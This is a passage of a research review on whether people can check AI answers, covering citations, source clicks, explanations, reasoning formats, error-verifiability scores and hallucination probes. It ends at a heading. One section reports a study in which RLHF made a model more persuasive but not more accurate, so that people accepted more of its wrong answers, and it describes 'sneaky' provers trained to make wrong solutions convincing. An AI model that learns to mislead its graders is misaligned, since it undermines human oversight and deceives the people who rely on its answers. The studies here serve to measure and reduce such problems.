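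*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations clearly helped participants answer questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. With only the AI's answer, participants recovered from 27.5% of its errors and agreed with 62.5% of its right answers. With an AI explanation as well, they recovered from 47.5% of its errors and agreed with 89.2% of its right answers. Explanations by human experts helped less. Only the group with AI explanations scored higher than the AI alone.

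An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. This fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer. But a reader can't check an explanation of where a study took place without the article. Even on LSAT questions, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

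The evidence for a claim about data can be a step in an analysis instead of a passage. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that showed people the steps and results behind a chatbot's claims about sequences of events. With these citations, people rated correct claims as more accurate than with no explanation, and incorrect claims as less accurate than with no explanation or with the program's code. A clear record of the analysis may therefore help reviewers more than the code that carried it out.

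### Explanations that argue both sides

Irons and colleagues suggest asking a model for a case for and against each answer, so that it does not recommend a verdict. They cite earlier studies, including one by Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024), in which this approach showed promise. They expect it to reduce overreliance but not eliminate it. The evidence is still limited, and Kim and colleagues note that Si's experiment had only 16 people in each condition.

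The approach should work best when the model can quote the source for only one side. For the false answer "Alberta, Canada", the model could quote the article's references to the Cairngorms when arguing against it, but would have nothing to quote in its favor. But the model would also have to argue against every right answer, and a persuasive objection could lead people to reject a right one. A test should measure both how many errors people catch and how many right answers they reject. Reviewers would still need the passages, since a model can misquote or misread the source on either side.

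### How often people open the sources

Irons and colleagues excluded participants who repeatedly failed to open the help they had been given, so the study's detection rates describe people who look at the evidence. Many people don't look at it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants clicked on a source in only 22% to 28% of the tasks that had links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one, while 45 clicked on one every time.

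When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a source link found the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click them. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on each question. They may have been more careful to begin with, so opening the source may not account for the whole difference. Even after opening a source, people agreed with most of the wrong answers.

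Ordinary searchers click far less. Pew Research Center found that people clicked on a link in Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The data came from 900 US adults and nearly 69,000 searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same percentages, probably from the same data, and adds that the difference in clicks on ordinary results remained after the researchers adjusted for the kind of search.

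These figures are more than a year old, and clicking has probably not become more common since. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026) reports a study by the company SparkToro, which found that 68% of US Google searches ended without a click in early 2026, up from 60% in 2024. Search Engine Land points out that the study does not isolate the effect of AI summaries.

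A 1% click rate means that people rarely follow the link under a summary to the cited page. It does not mean that they leave 99% of doubtful claims unchecked, because many searches are for trivial facts, and some people check an answer by opening an ordinary result or searching again.

Differences in how easily participants could reach the source probably explain part of the gap between experiments. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Only three of the 208 never opened any. Participants were paid to check facts, so people using an ordinary search page with the same design might open documents much less often. Still, displaying the passage beside the claim is easy and would help even readers who never click.

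### Citations that people trust without reading

Citations can make an answer seem more reliable to people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a Google search for pages that matched the answer, while others got random links from other people's questions.

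In a study by Ding and colleagues, answers without citations had an average trust rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In their analysis, having citations added 0.39 points to the rating, but having random ones took away 0.27, leaving a benefit of about 0.13 points that could easily be due to chance. Relevant citations clearly increased trust, but the results do not establish the paper's claim that random ones did too.

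Ding and colleagues counted participants as checking a citation when they moved the mouse over its number, which showed the link's address. Participants did this for 9.8% of the answers with citations. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because they checked answers they already doubted. Those who found a random link did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

The study shows that a citation can increase trust without anyone reading the cited page. This is a concern because audits have found that many citations don't support the claims attached to them. However, the study did not record whether the answers were right, so it cannot show that citations made people accept more errors.

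### How academic researchers check answers

Specialists might check more carefully, but Irons, Warren and Kim all tested members of the public. Irons and colleagues suspect that professional data curators would be less inclined to accept AI explanations. *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) offers some evidence of how specialists work. The researchers watched 16 academics, mostly PhD students, use AI chatbots for research tasks they had already planned. The participants thought aloud for 30 minutes and did not know the study was about checking. The researchers did not plant errors or measure detection rates.

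These academics knew that chatbots make mistakes, and nine said they didn't trust them, but they still checked selectively. Knowing the subject often helped them notice a suspicious claim, but familiar names and concepts could also reassure them. When the topic was new, some were more cautious, while one admitted accepting whatever sounded plausible. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without further checking. One of them decided that it "kind of doesn't matter" that a chatbot had named the wrong version of a model.

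A successful check could also make reviewers less careful. One participant looked up a quotation, found its two parts in separate sentences of the same paragraph, and then did not check the next two quotations.

When participants did open a source, they often had trouble finding the relevant passage. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory", found nothing, and succeeded only after removing the word "theory". Others failed because the chatbot had reworded the source. Chatbots also listed papers that had relevant-sounding titles but did not support the claims. One participant rejected a potentially useful paper because an AI tool had incorrectly labeled it a systematic review. An exact quotation with its location would have prevented some of these problems.

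Six participants said they would check a claim only when they needed it for their own work, such as a thesis chapter. This saves effort on claims they never use. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen. They also cite research showing that information people first accept as true can keep influencing their reasoning even after a correction.

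## Does a model's written reasoning help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Readers who don't open the sources can judge an answer only by its text, which often includes reasons. A chatbot may show its working on a mathematics problem or explain why its answer to a history question is right. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that mainstream products tend to hide the intermediate steps, so users often see only part of the model's reasoning. Whether the displayed reasoning matches the model's actual process is a separate question. It helps a reader decide whether to accept an answer only if it looks different when the answer is wrong.

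### Error verifiability

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring error verifiability, which is how well the reasons displayed with an answer, called its justification, let a rater judge whether the answer is correct. The rater can be a person or a model.

Raters judge answers with and without their justifications. The answers fall into four cells, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the justification. For each cell, *v* is the share of answers that the rater judges correctly with the justification. The balanced score is the average of the four shares:

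$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{v_{\text{TP}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FP}}}{4}.$$

Here is an invented example with 100 answers, 80 of them right.

| Cell | Answer | Verdict without justification | Answers in cell | Correct verdicts with justification | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP (true positive) | Right | Accept | 70 | 70 | 1.0 |
| FN (false negative) | Right | Reject | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
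| TN (true negative) | Wrong | Reject | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| FP (false positive) | Wrong | Accept | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

The balanced score is (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1)/4 = 0.625. A rater who accepted every answer would score (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, even though 80% of their verdicts would be correct, because they would misjudge every wrong answer. Random guessing also scores 0.5, as does a rater who ignores the justifications and repeats every original verdict.

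The score can still hide a drop in the number of errors the rater catches. In the example, the justifications raise the rater's accuracy from 80% to 85%, and the score is above 0.5, but the rater catches only 6 of the 20 errors, down from 10 without the justifications. If missed errors are a concern, it helps to look at the two cells for wrong answers separately.

### Nineteen students and forty problems

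Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to 40 competition-level mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. The students had all passed a screening test on similar problems. Each judged eight answers without justifications and eight with them, and never saw the same problem twice. They had about three minutes per problem and could not use scratch paper or a calculator.

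The students were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% of the time with it. The difference is about four judgments, too few to establish that justifications hurt, and the experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Because of the screening test, these students probably also needed less help than most people would.

Three small commercial models judged the same 40 answers. When they had to reply immediately, they were right 55% of the time without the justification and 85% with it. When they could reason first, they were right 85% of the time without it. The justification seems to have replaced reasoning that the models could have done themselves, which would explain why it did not help students who were already doing that reasoning.

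Zhu and colleagues then used the three models as raters in much larger tests. They call the models' agreement with the students high, but it was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually call that level moderate, so the larger tests are only a rough guide to how people would judge the same answers.

### Stronger models and harder mistakes

The larger tests covered seven models and used 200 questions from each of five question sets. More accurate models tended to have lower balanced scores, mainly because the raters missed more of their wrong answers. These are the results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many academic subjects.

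| Model | Accuracy | Balanced score | Wrong, rejected without justification: still rejected with it | Wrong, accepted without: rejected with it | Right, rejected without: accepted with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56% | 0.65 | 84% | 48% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 0.63 | 66% | 33% | 58% |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.65 | 84% | 32% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71% | 0.64 | 57% | 43% | 64% |
| Grok-4 | 72% | 0.54 | 20% | 7% | 90% |
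| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.59 | 35% | 17% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 0.56 | 28% | 5% | 93% |

When the raters were given justifications from DeepSeek-V3, they accepted nearly every answer. They accepted 93% of the right answers they had first rejected, but also most of the wrong answers they had first rejected. Similarly, in experiments by Irons and Kim, explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers.

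The cause of this pattern is unclear. DeepSeek-V3 got only about 33 of the 200 questions wrong, and these were probably hard questions on which any rater would struggle to spot an error. A weaker model also fails on easy questions, where its mistakes are more obvious. To separate the effect of question difficulty from that of the justifications, researchers would have to compare different models' justifications for the same wrong answers.

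On the mathematics sets, the strongest models made so few errors that their scores mean little. DeepSeek-V3, for example, got three of the 200 competition problems wrong. Llama 4 Maverick was a clear exception to the trend, with the best balanced score on those problems (0.83) and an accuracy of 90%.

Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through their training. After a model has learned to imitate good answers, developers often give it preference training, in which it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. This stage raised the accuracy of Tulu 3.1 8B on grade-school mathematics problems from 66% to 82%. But before it, raters who saw the model's justification caught 72% of the wrong answers that they accepted without it, and afterwards they caught only 60%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that preference training makes wrong answers sound more fluent. As before, the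 drop may instead have occurred because the remaining errors were harder to catch.

They conclude that post-training does not consistently improve verifiability, but their full results are more favorable. In all eight comparisons listed, the post-trained model had a higher balanced score than its base model, by 0.05 to 0.13, mostly because raters became much better at recognizing right answers. In all eight, raters who saw the post-trained model's justifications were also less likely to keep rejecting wrong answers they had rejected without a justification. That second change may matter more to someone checking a model's output.

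### Changing the style or adding a check

Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting justifications in a different style did not reliably help readers spot errors. They had a model rewrite the justifications as numbered steps, in formal language or in fewer words, without changing the answers. On grade-school mathematics, all three styles lowered the balanced score for all three models tested. Elsewhere the effects were small and mixed. Making only the least confident answers sound uncertain worked no better than making every answer sound uncertain.

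Two methods that added information did better. In the one for mathematics, the rewriting model compared the answer with several other attempts at the same problem and noted where they disagreed. It then rewrote the justification to point out the doubtful steps, but kept the final answer. This raised the balanced score by 0.02 to 0.08 for every model on both mathematics sets. On grade-school problems, raters caught 61% of the Tulu errors they had accepted without a justification, up from 42%.

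The same method failed on factual questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the share of such Tulu errors that raters caught fell from 42% to about 20%. Wrong attempts at a calculation often give different numbers, but several attempts at a factual question can repeat the same popular myth, which makes their agreement look like confirmation. Zhu and colleagues point out that a factual justification consists of separate claims that must each be verified, and the small model doing the rewriting lacked the knowledge to verify them.

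For factual questions, they therefore used an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check the justification. The small model split the justification into atomic claims, Claude labeled each one correct, incorrect or not verifiable, and the small model added a visible note beside each claim with a problem. Balanced scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, raters caught 51% of the errors they had accepted without a justification, up from 29%.

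This is good evidence that readers need information the original writer lacked, but the notes are only one model's opinion of another model's answer. The prompt gave Claude the question, the claim and the full answer, but no source documents. If Claude shared the misconception, the note would be missing or wrong, and a reader could not tell. Adding the passage that contradicts the claim would let the reader confirm the objection. Zhu and colleagues also tested both methods only with models as raters, so we don't yet know whether people benefit.

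### What a reader can check on the page

Suppose a shop takes 20% off the price of a jacket and charges $40. A model answers that the original price was $48 "because 40 × 1.2 = 48". A reader can take 20% off $48, get $38.40 and see that the answer is wrong. The justification adds no facts to the question, but it shows the mistaken step, so the reader can find the error faster than by solving the problem from scratch.

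Suppose a model writes that feeding pine martens cut their predation by 83% "because well-fed martens had less reason to hunt for eggs". That reason would be just as plausible if the figure were 58% or 30%, so it doesn't help the reader check the number, and it is a further claim that may need checking. Reasoning about empirical facts can expose an error when it contradicts itself, for instance if the model also wrote that predation fell from 53% to 22%, which is a reduction of about 58%, but otherwise the reader needs a source.

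A justification that adds no evidence can be worth reading in mathematics, because readers can check the steps, but for an empirical claim it mostly makes the answer sound more convincing.

Even when people can check a model's steps, they may not do so successfully. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked 80 people to judge a model's solutions to grade-school word problems, half of them wrong. One group saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the other saw self-contained steps that each stated their goal and assumptions and linked to the steps they depended on. People found the structured version more useful and easier to use, but they judged 62% of its solutions correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary reasoning, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both figures are low, since guessing would give 50%. Schröppel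 suggests that length may have canceled out the benefits of the structured solutions, which were about three times as long.

### The format people prefer

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting reasoning. Their 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked at GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering. The researchers planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some solutions and asked participants which step, if any, contained an error.

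| Format | Chosen as best overall | Errors reported in sound reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

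Participants found far more of the planted errors in plain step-by-step reasoning, although the largest group of them preferred a plan followed by a solution. Participants also rated the step-by-step version easiest to understand and were most willing to rely on it. A product team that chose the format users said they liked best could end up with one that makes mistakes harder to find.

Some of these differences are tiny. The lead in preference was two people, 13 against 11. The percentages for false reports are consistent with 2 of 26 judgments for plain reasoning and 5 of 26 for plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in locating errors, 95.5% against 57.1%, is much harder to attribute to chance.

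The comparison was somewhat uneven because, for the factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors in only two formats, the series of smaller problems and the template, so those formats were tested on different material. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without, which let them compare solutions in a way ordinary users can't. Splitting a problem into smaller ones worked almost as well as plain reasoning for locating errors, so the experiment doesn't show that simpler formats are better in general.

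### Missing steps and confident words

People can check only the reasoning steps that a model writes down. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning about whether someone's behavior was morally acceptable. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short description, the model's reasoning and its verdict. Some versions of the reasoning left out a needed step, some contained a contradiction and some added an invented detail.

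| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

People who noticed a planted error rated their trust at 2.0 on average. Those who missed it gave 3.1, almost the same as people shown reasoning with no planted error. Trust was also closely correlated with agreement with the verdict. People may have examined the reasoning less because they already agreed, or they may have kept agreeing because they had noticed nothing wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

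The question's wording may partly explain why participants caught so few missing steps. Park and colleagues asked whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", and someone who noticed a gap might not have called it that. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to need stating. Still, six AI models given the same task also detected fewer missing steps (30% to 68%) than contradictions (70% to 94%). When the researchers asked one model to look for omissions, it found 90% of them but also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

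Missing steps were also the most common flaw in reasoning the models produced on their own, according to a judge model. The equivalent in a factual claim is a dropped qualifier, such as the missing "artificial" in the capercaillie answer. A reader can't notice this kind of omission from the sentence alone.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. When it used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", 40.5% of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for cautious wording. Trust and agreement hardly changed. These percentages appear to include reasoning without planted errors, so part of the drop with confident wording could come from fewer people reporting errors that weren't there. These results concern moral judgments, which people can't look up in a source, and people might read more skeptically when they can check a claim.

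### How long should the reasoning be?

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that medium-length explanations help people catch the most errors. They gave 24 professionals a set of 15 answers, with explanations, to questions from a critical-thinking test. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion so that it no longer followed from the reasoning. They estimated that people would catch 25% of the wrong answers with short explanations, 54% with medium ones and 31% with long ones.

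This is weak evidence for an ideal length. The seven wrong answers were split across three lengths, with two or three at each, so one unusually easy question could have produced the peak. The uncertainty ranges are wide, from 36% to 71% for medium explanations and from 17% to 49% for long ones. Friedman and colleagues also did not write the same explanation at different lengths. Even the longest explanation had only 150 words, far fewer than a typical research report.

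The low detection rates are more informative. Every wrong conclusion conflicted with the reasoning just above it, so participants could have detected the error from the text alone. Some wrote that the reasoning seemed fine until a switch at the end, but many accepted the conclusion anyway. Friedman and colleagues suggest displaying the reasoning and the conclusion separately to make such conflicts easier to see, but they have not tested this.

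### Training models to write checkable reasoning

Developers could train models to write reasoning that exposes their mistakes, but ordinary training may make those mistakes harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this training made a small model more persuasive but no more accurate. People had three minutes to judge its answers to questions about long stories. They accepted between 41% and 47% of its wrong answers before the training and between 65% and 70% afterwards, depending on the reward model.

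Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original training setup. The reward models were never given the stories, and the model being trained received versions cut so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, more than 85% of the questions were impossible to answer from them. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could only learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the training with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations, and they accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. The original result is therefore poor evidence about standard training, but it is a fair warning about training on factual questions when graders cannot see the source.

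In a prover-verifier game, one model writes solutions and a weaker model learns to judge them. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, call the writer's solutions checkable if some verifier accepts every correct solution by that writer (completeness) and rejects every solution with a wrong answer, however cleverly anyone has written it (soundness). To move toward soundness, the trainers also reward a "sneaky" writer for making wrong answers convincing, and the verifier learns to reject them.

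Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that this training made their model less accurate, an effect they called a legibility tax. The model solved 60% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. Their system scored 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while their version of the older method scored 22.3%. They note that the model in their version of the older method could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain some of the difference. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

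A verifier can in principle catch every wrong answer to a math problem by checking the written reasoning alone, because a wrong answer requires a wrong step somewhere. This doesn't work for empirical facts, because the reasoning behind a false claim can be as orderly as the reasoning behind a true one. A verifier without the study or prior knowledge of it would have no basis for accepting "predation fell to 22%" and rejecting "predation fell to 12%", even if the model had been trained to write more clearly.

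A more modest goal would be for models to mark which parts of their reasoning a reader can check. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) proposes training models to state their assumptions and to distinguish checkable claims from steps that need broader interpretation. The paper tested lightweight automatic checks that run while a model reasons. Depending on the model, these checks found a violation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers and gave no warning about the rest.

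## Can a model's confidence or internal signals show which claims to doubt?

Developers can also look for signs that a model was uncertain as it wrote. These signs require no sources, and some take almost no extra work to collect. If they were accurate, a reviewer with 100 claims and one hour could start with the doubtful ones. The main signs are the probability the model assigns to its words, the agreement among repeated answers, the confidence it states and the patterns in its internal activity.

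### Where the signals come from

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so this signal takes no extra computation. If a model gives "Cairngorms" a probability of 0.95, all the alternatives together had only 0.05. A low probability is harder to interpret, because it can reflect a choice between wordings. For example, probability is split between "nearly halved" and "fell by almost half" even though they mean the same thing.

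Comparing repeated answers avoids that problem. A program asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates how spread out they are. The standard measure, semantic entropy, is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*. If all five answers say that predation fell to 22%, the entropy is 0. If four say 22% and one says 27%, it is 0.50, and if all five differ, it is 1.61. The method multiplies the cost of every answer.

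A model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models' stated confidence often failed to match their accuracy.

Probes read a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers set the weights using examples labeled right or wrong. Running a probe takes very little extra computation, but it requires access to activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

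### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if claims with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other score. Here are two invented systems that each give the same scores to 1,000 claims.

| Confidence | Claims | Right, calibrated system | Right, overconfident system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 | 510 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 195 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 35 |

In the overconfident system, claims scored at 95% are correct 85% of the time. The scores still rank claims correctly by how likely they are to be true, so a reviewer could use them to decide which to check first, but not which are safe to skip.

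Calibration still leaves errors in the top group. The calibrated system makes 140 errors, 30 of them among the claims scored 95%. A reviewer who checked only the other 400 claims could catch at most 110 errors, or 79%.

A score can also be calibrated but useless for deciding which claims to check first. If the first system gave every claim a score of 86%, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 860 of the 1,000 claims are right, but the scores would not separate the wrong claims from the right ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong claim is scored as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

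### Probes for invented names

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They asked models for long, detailed answers on topics such as virology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or date and labeled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted items with either of the last two labels as invented.

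These labels contain many mistakes. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. The labeling process caught 81% of the errors planted in text based on Wikipedia and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Counting "not enough information" as invented may also train a probe to flag real but obscure names.

Even so, the probes did much better than the older signals. These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

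| Material | Word probability | Repeated answers | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model, improve detection but can change what the model writes. The training data included neither the medical prompts nor the mathematics problems, so the probes had learned more than a list of suspicious names.

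A probe with an AUC of 0.90 can still miss many invented items. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the genuine items in long answers, the best probe caught about 70% of the invented ones. Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 names and dates, 100 of them invented. The probe would flag 70 invented items and 90 genuine ones. A reviewer who checked only those 160 would find most of the errors by checking about a sixth of the items, but would miss the 30 errors among the 840 unflagged items.

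Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer as soon as the probe's score crossed a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. They consider the probes too unreliable to use in products.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used the same collection of prompts to build a system that acts on the warnings. One probe finds checkable claims in the output of Gemma 3 12B, and another estimates the probability that each is invented. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. Further probes score the retractions and corrections, and the researchers used those scores as rewards in training. With the probes still running, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer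 initial errors. The rest came from the retractions and corrections that the probes triggered, so most of the benefit depends on running the probes.

### New models and new subjects

A probe can work on text that another model wrote. Obeso and colleagues ran each model's answers through the other models and their probes, and the AUC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. A company could therefore check a commercial chatbot's answers by running them through an open model fitted with a probe.

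*Grounding Probes* (2026) tests this arrangement with a separate "observer" model. Its probe had an AUC of 0.894 on all test answers together but averaged 0.859 across the separate tasks. The first figure is higher partly because error rates differ between tasks and models, so a probe can score better by detecting which task an answer comes from. The paper covers only English and makes no claims about medicine, law or finance.

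The success of outside observers suggests that these probes partly measure how unfamiliar a statement is to the model reading it. If so, they would wrongly flag true statements when the observer lacks facts that the writing model has learned. Obeso and colleagues found that all their probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller models had not learned enough to recognize correct facts.

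Classifiers that read a model's internal signals can be much less accurate on a new subject. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested classifiers that read a small set of neurons associated with false answers. Across five small models, the average AUC was 0.783 when the training and test questions came from the same field and 0.563 when they came from different fields. But the tasks also differed across the six fields. The general questions asked for facts, the financial ones asked whether a phrase was positive or negative, and the programming ones asked whether code had a security flaw. The drop may therefore be due as much to the change of task as to the change of subject. The probes in the table above kept their accuracy on medical prompts, which asked for long written answers like those in the training data.

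High scores on prepared examples are also a poor guide to how well a method detects errors in a model's own writing. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) reached an average AUC of 0.952 with a very simple probe on three small models. Nearly all the signal came from the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, and removing that difference reduced detection to chance. But the researchers supplied both the right and the wrong answers, and they limit their conclusions to that setup.

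### Familiar names and wrong facts

Researchers have found part of the mechanism behind some of these signals. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the researchers found circuits that make the model decline to answer by default. When a question contains a name the model recognizes, other features suppress those circuits and the model answers. This suppression can happen even when the model doesn't have the requested fact, and the model then makes up an answer.

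*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the difference between recognizing a name and knowing the facts. Brzezinka asked four Polish models who or what a name referred to, using 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in each of four categories, such as athletes and cities. Before the models had written a word, a probe separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.99 to 1.00).

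The answers were far less reliable. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each athlete and counted a famous athlete as a pass only if all five answers were correct.

| Model size (parameters) | Famous athletes passed, strict grading (of 42) | Famous athletes passed, lenient grading (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

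The strict grading exaggerates the problem because it sometimes failed answers that had only run out of space. Under either standard, the smallest model recognized famous athletes but usually got something about them wrong. Within the famous group, neither the probe nor the study's other internal measures reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. Using repeated answers seemed to work better, with an AUC of up to 0.87, but that figure covers all 126 athletes, including the invented ones, so it can't be fairly compared with the results for famous athletes alone.

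The models also made almost no use of the signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or invented, they declined twice and hedged once. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some other models tend to decline when asked about little-known people, while others always write a confident biography.

Cheang and colleagues examined errors that come from associations a model learned in training. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, which helps a model answer correctly that he studied in Chicago but can also lead it to write that he was born there. To identify these errors, they blocked information from passing from the person's name to the answer. If this changed the model's output more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as coming from a learned association. They then measured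 how well several signals could separate each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal, Llama 3 8B | AUC for other errors | AUC for errors from learned associations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Methods based on repeated answers also performed poorly on the learned errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, true or false. Their way of sorting the errors guaranteed some resemblance between learned errors and correct answers, but they found the same resemblance in measurements not used in the sorting. They tested only two small models, on questions with short answers.

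Learned errors, which the signals miss, made up 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors overall and about 29% of its errors on the subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages. People probably ask about popular subjects more often, so these errors may be common in everyday use.

### What a warning proves

Like a sign that a model was guessing, a warning raises the odds that a claim is wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{right})}.$$

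In the example with 100 invented items out of 1,000, the odds that an item is invented are 1 to 9 before any flag. The probe flags 70% of the invented items and 10% of the genuine ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by seven, to 7 to 9. A flagged item therefore has a 44% chance of being invented, up from 10%, while an unflagged item has a 3.6% chance.

But a flag, like any account of a model's process, comes with no evidence about the world. A reader who sees one on "1.90 chicks per hen" still needs the study to check the number.

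Every signal could fail to flag the mistaken 83% reduction in marten predation. If a model had learned the figure from the 2025 paper, it might give "83%" a high probability, repeat it in five answers out of five and state that it was confident. A probe could detect recall, because the model would be recalling a published sentence. The reviewer would find the mistake only by checking the 2024 study.

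A probe can also flag true claims. Few training texts are likely to mention that the experiment used 720 artificial nests, so a probe might flag that number even though it appears in the study.

### What people think "confidence" means

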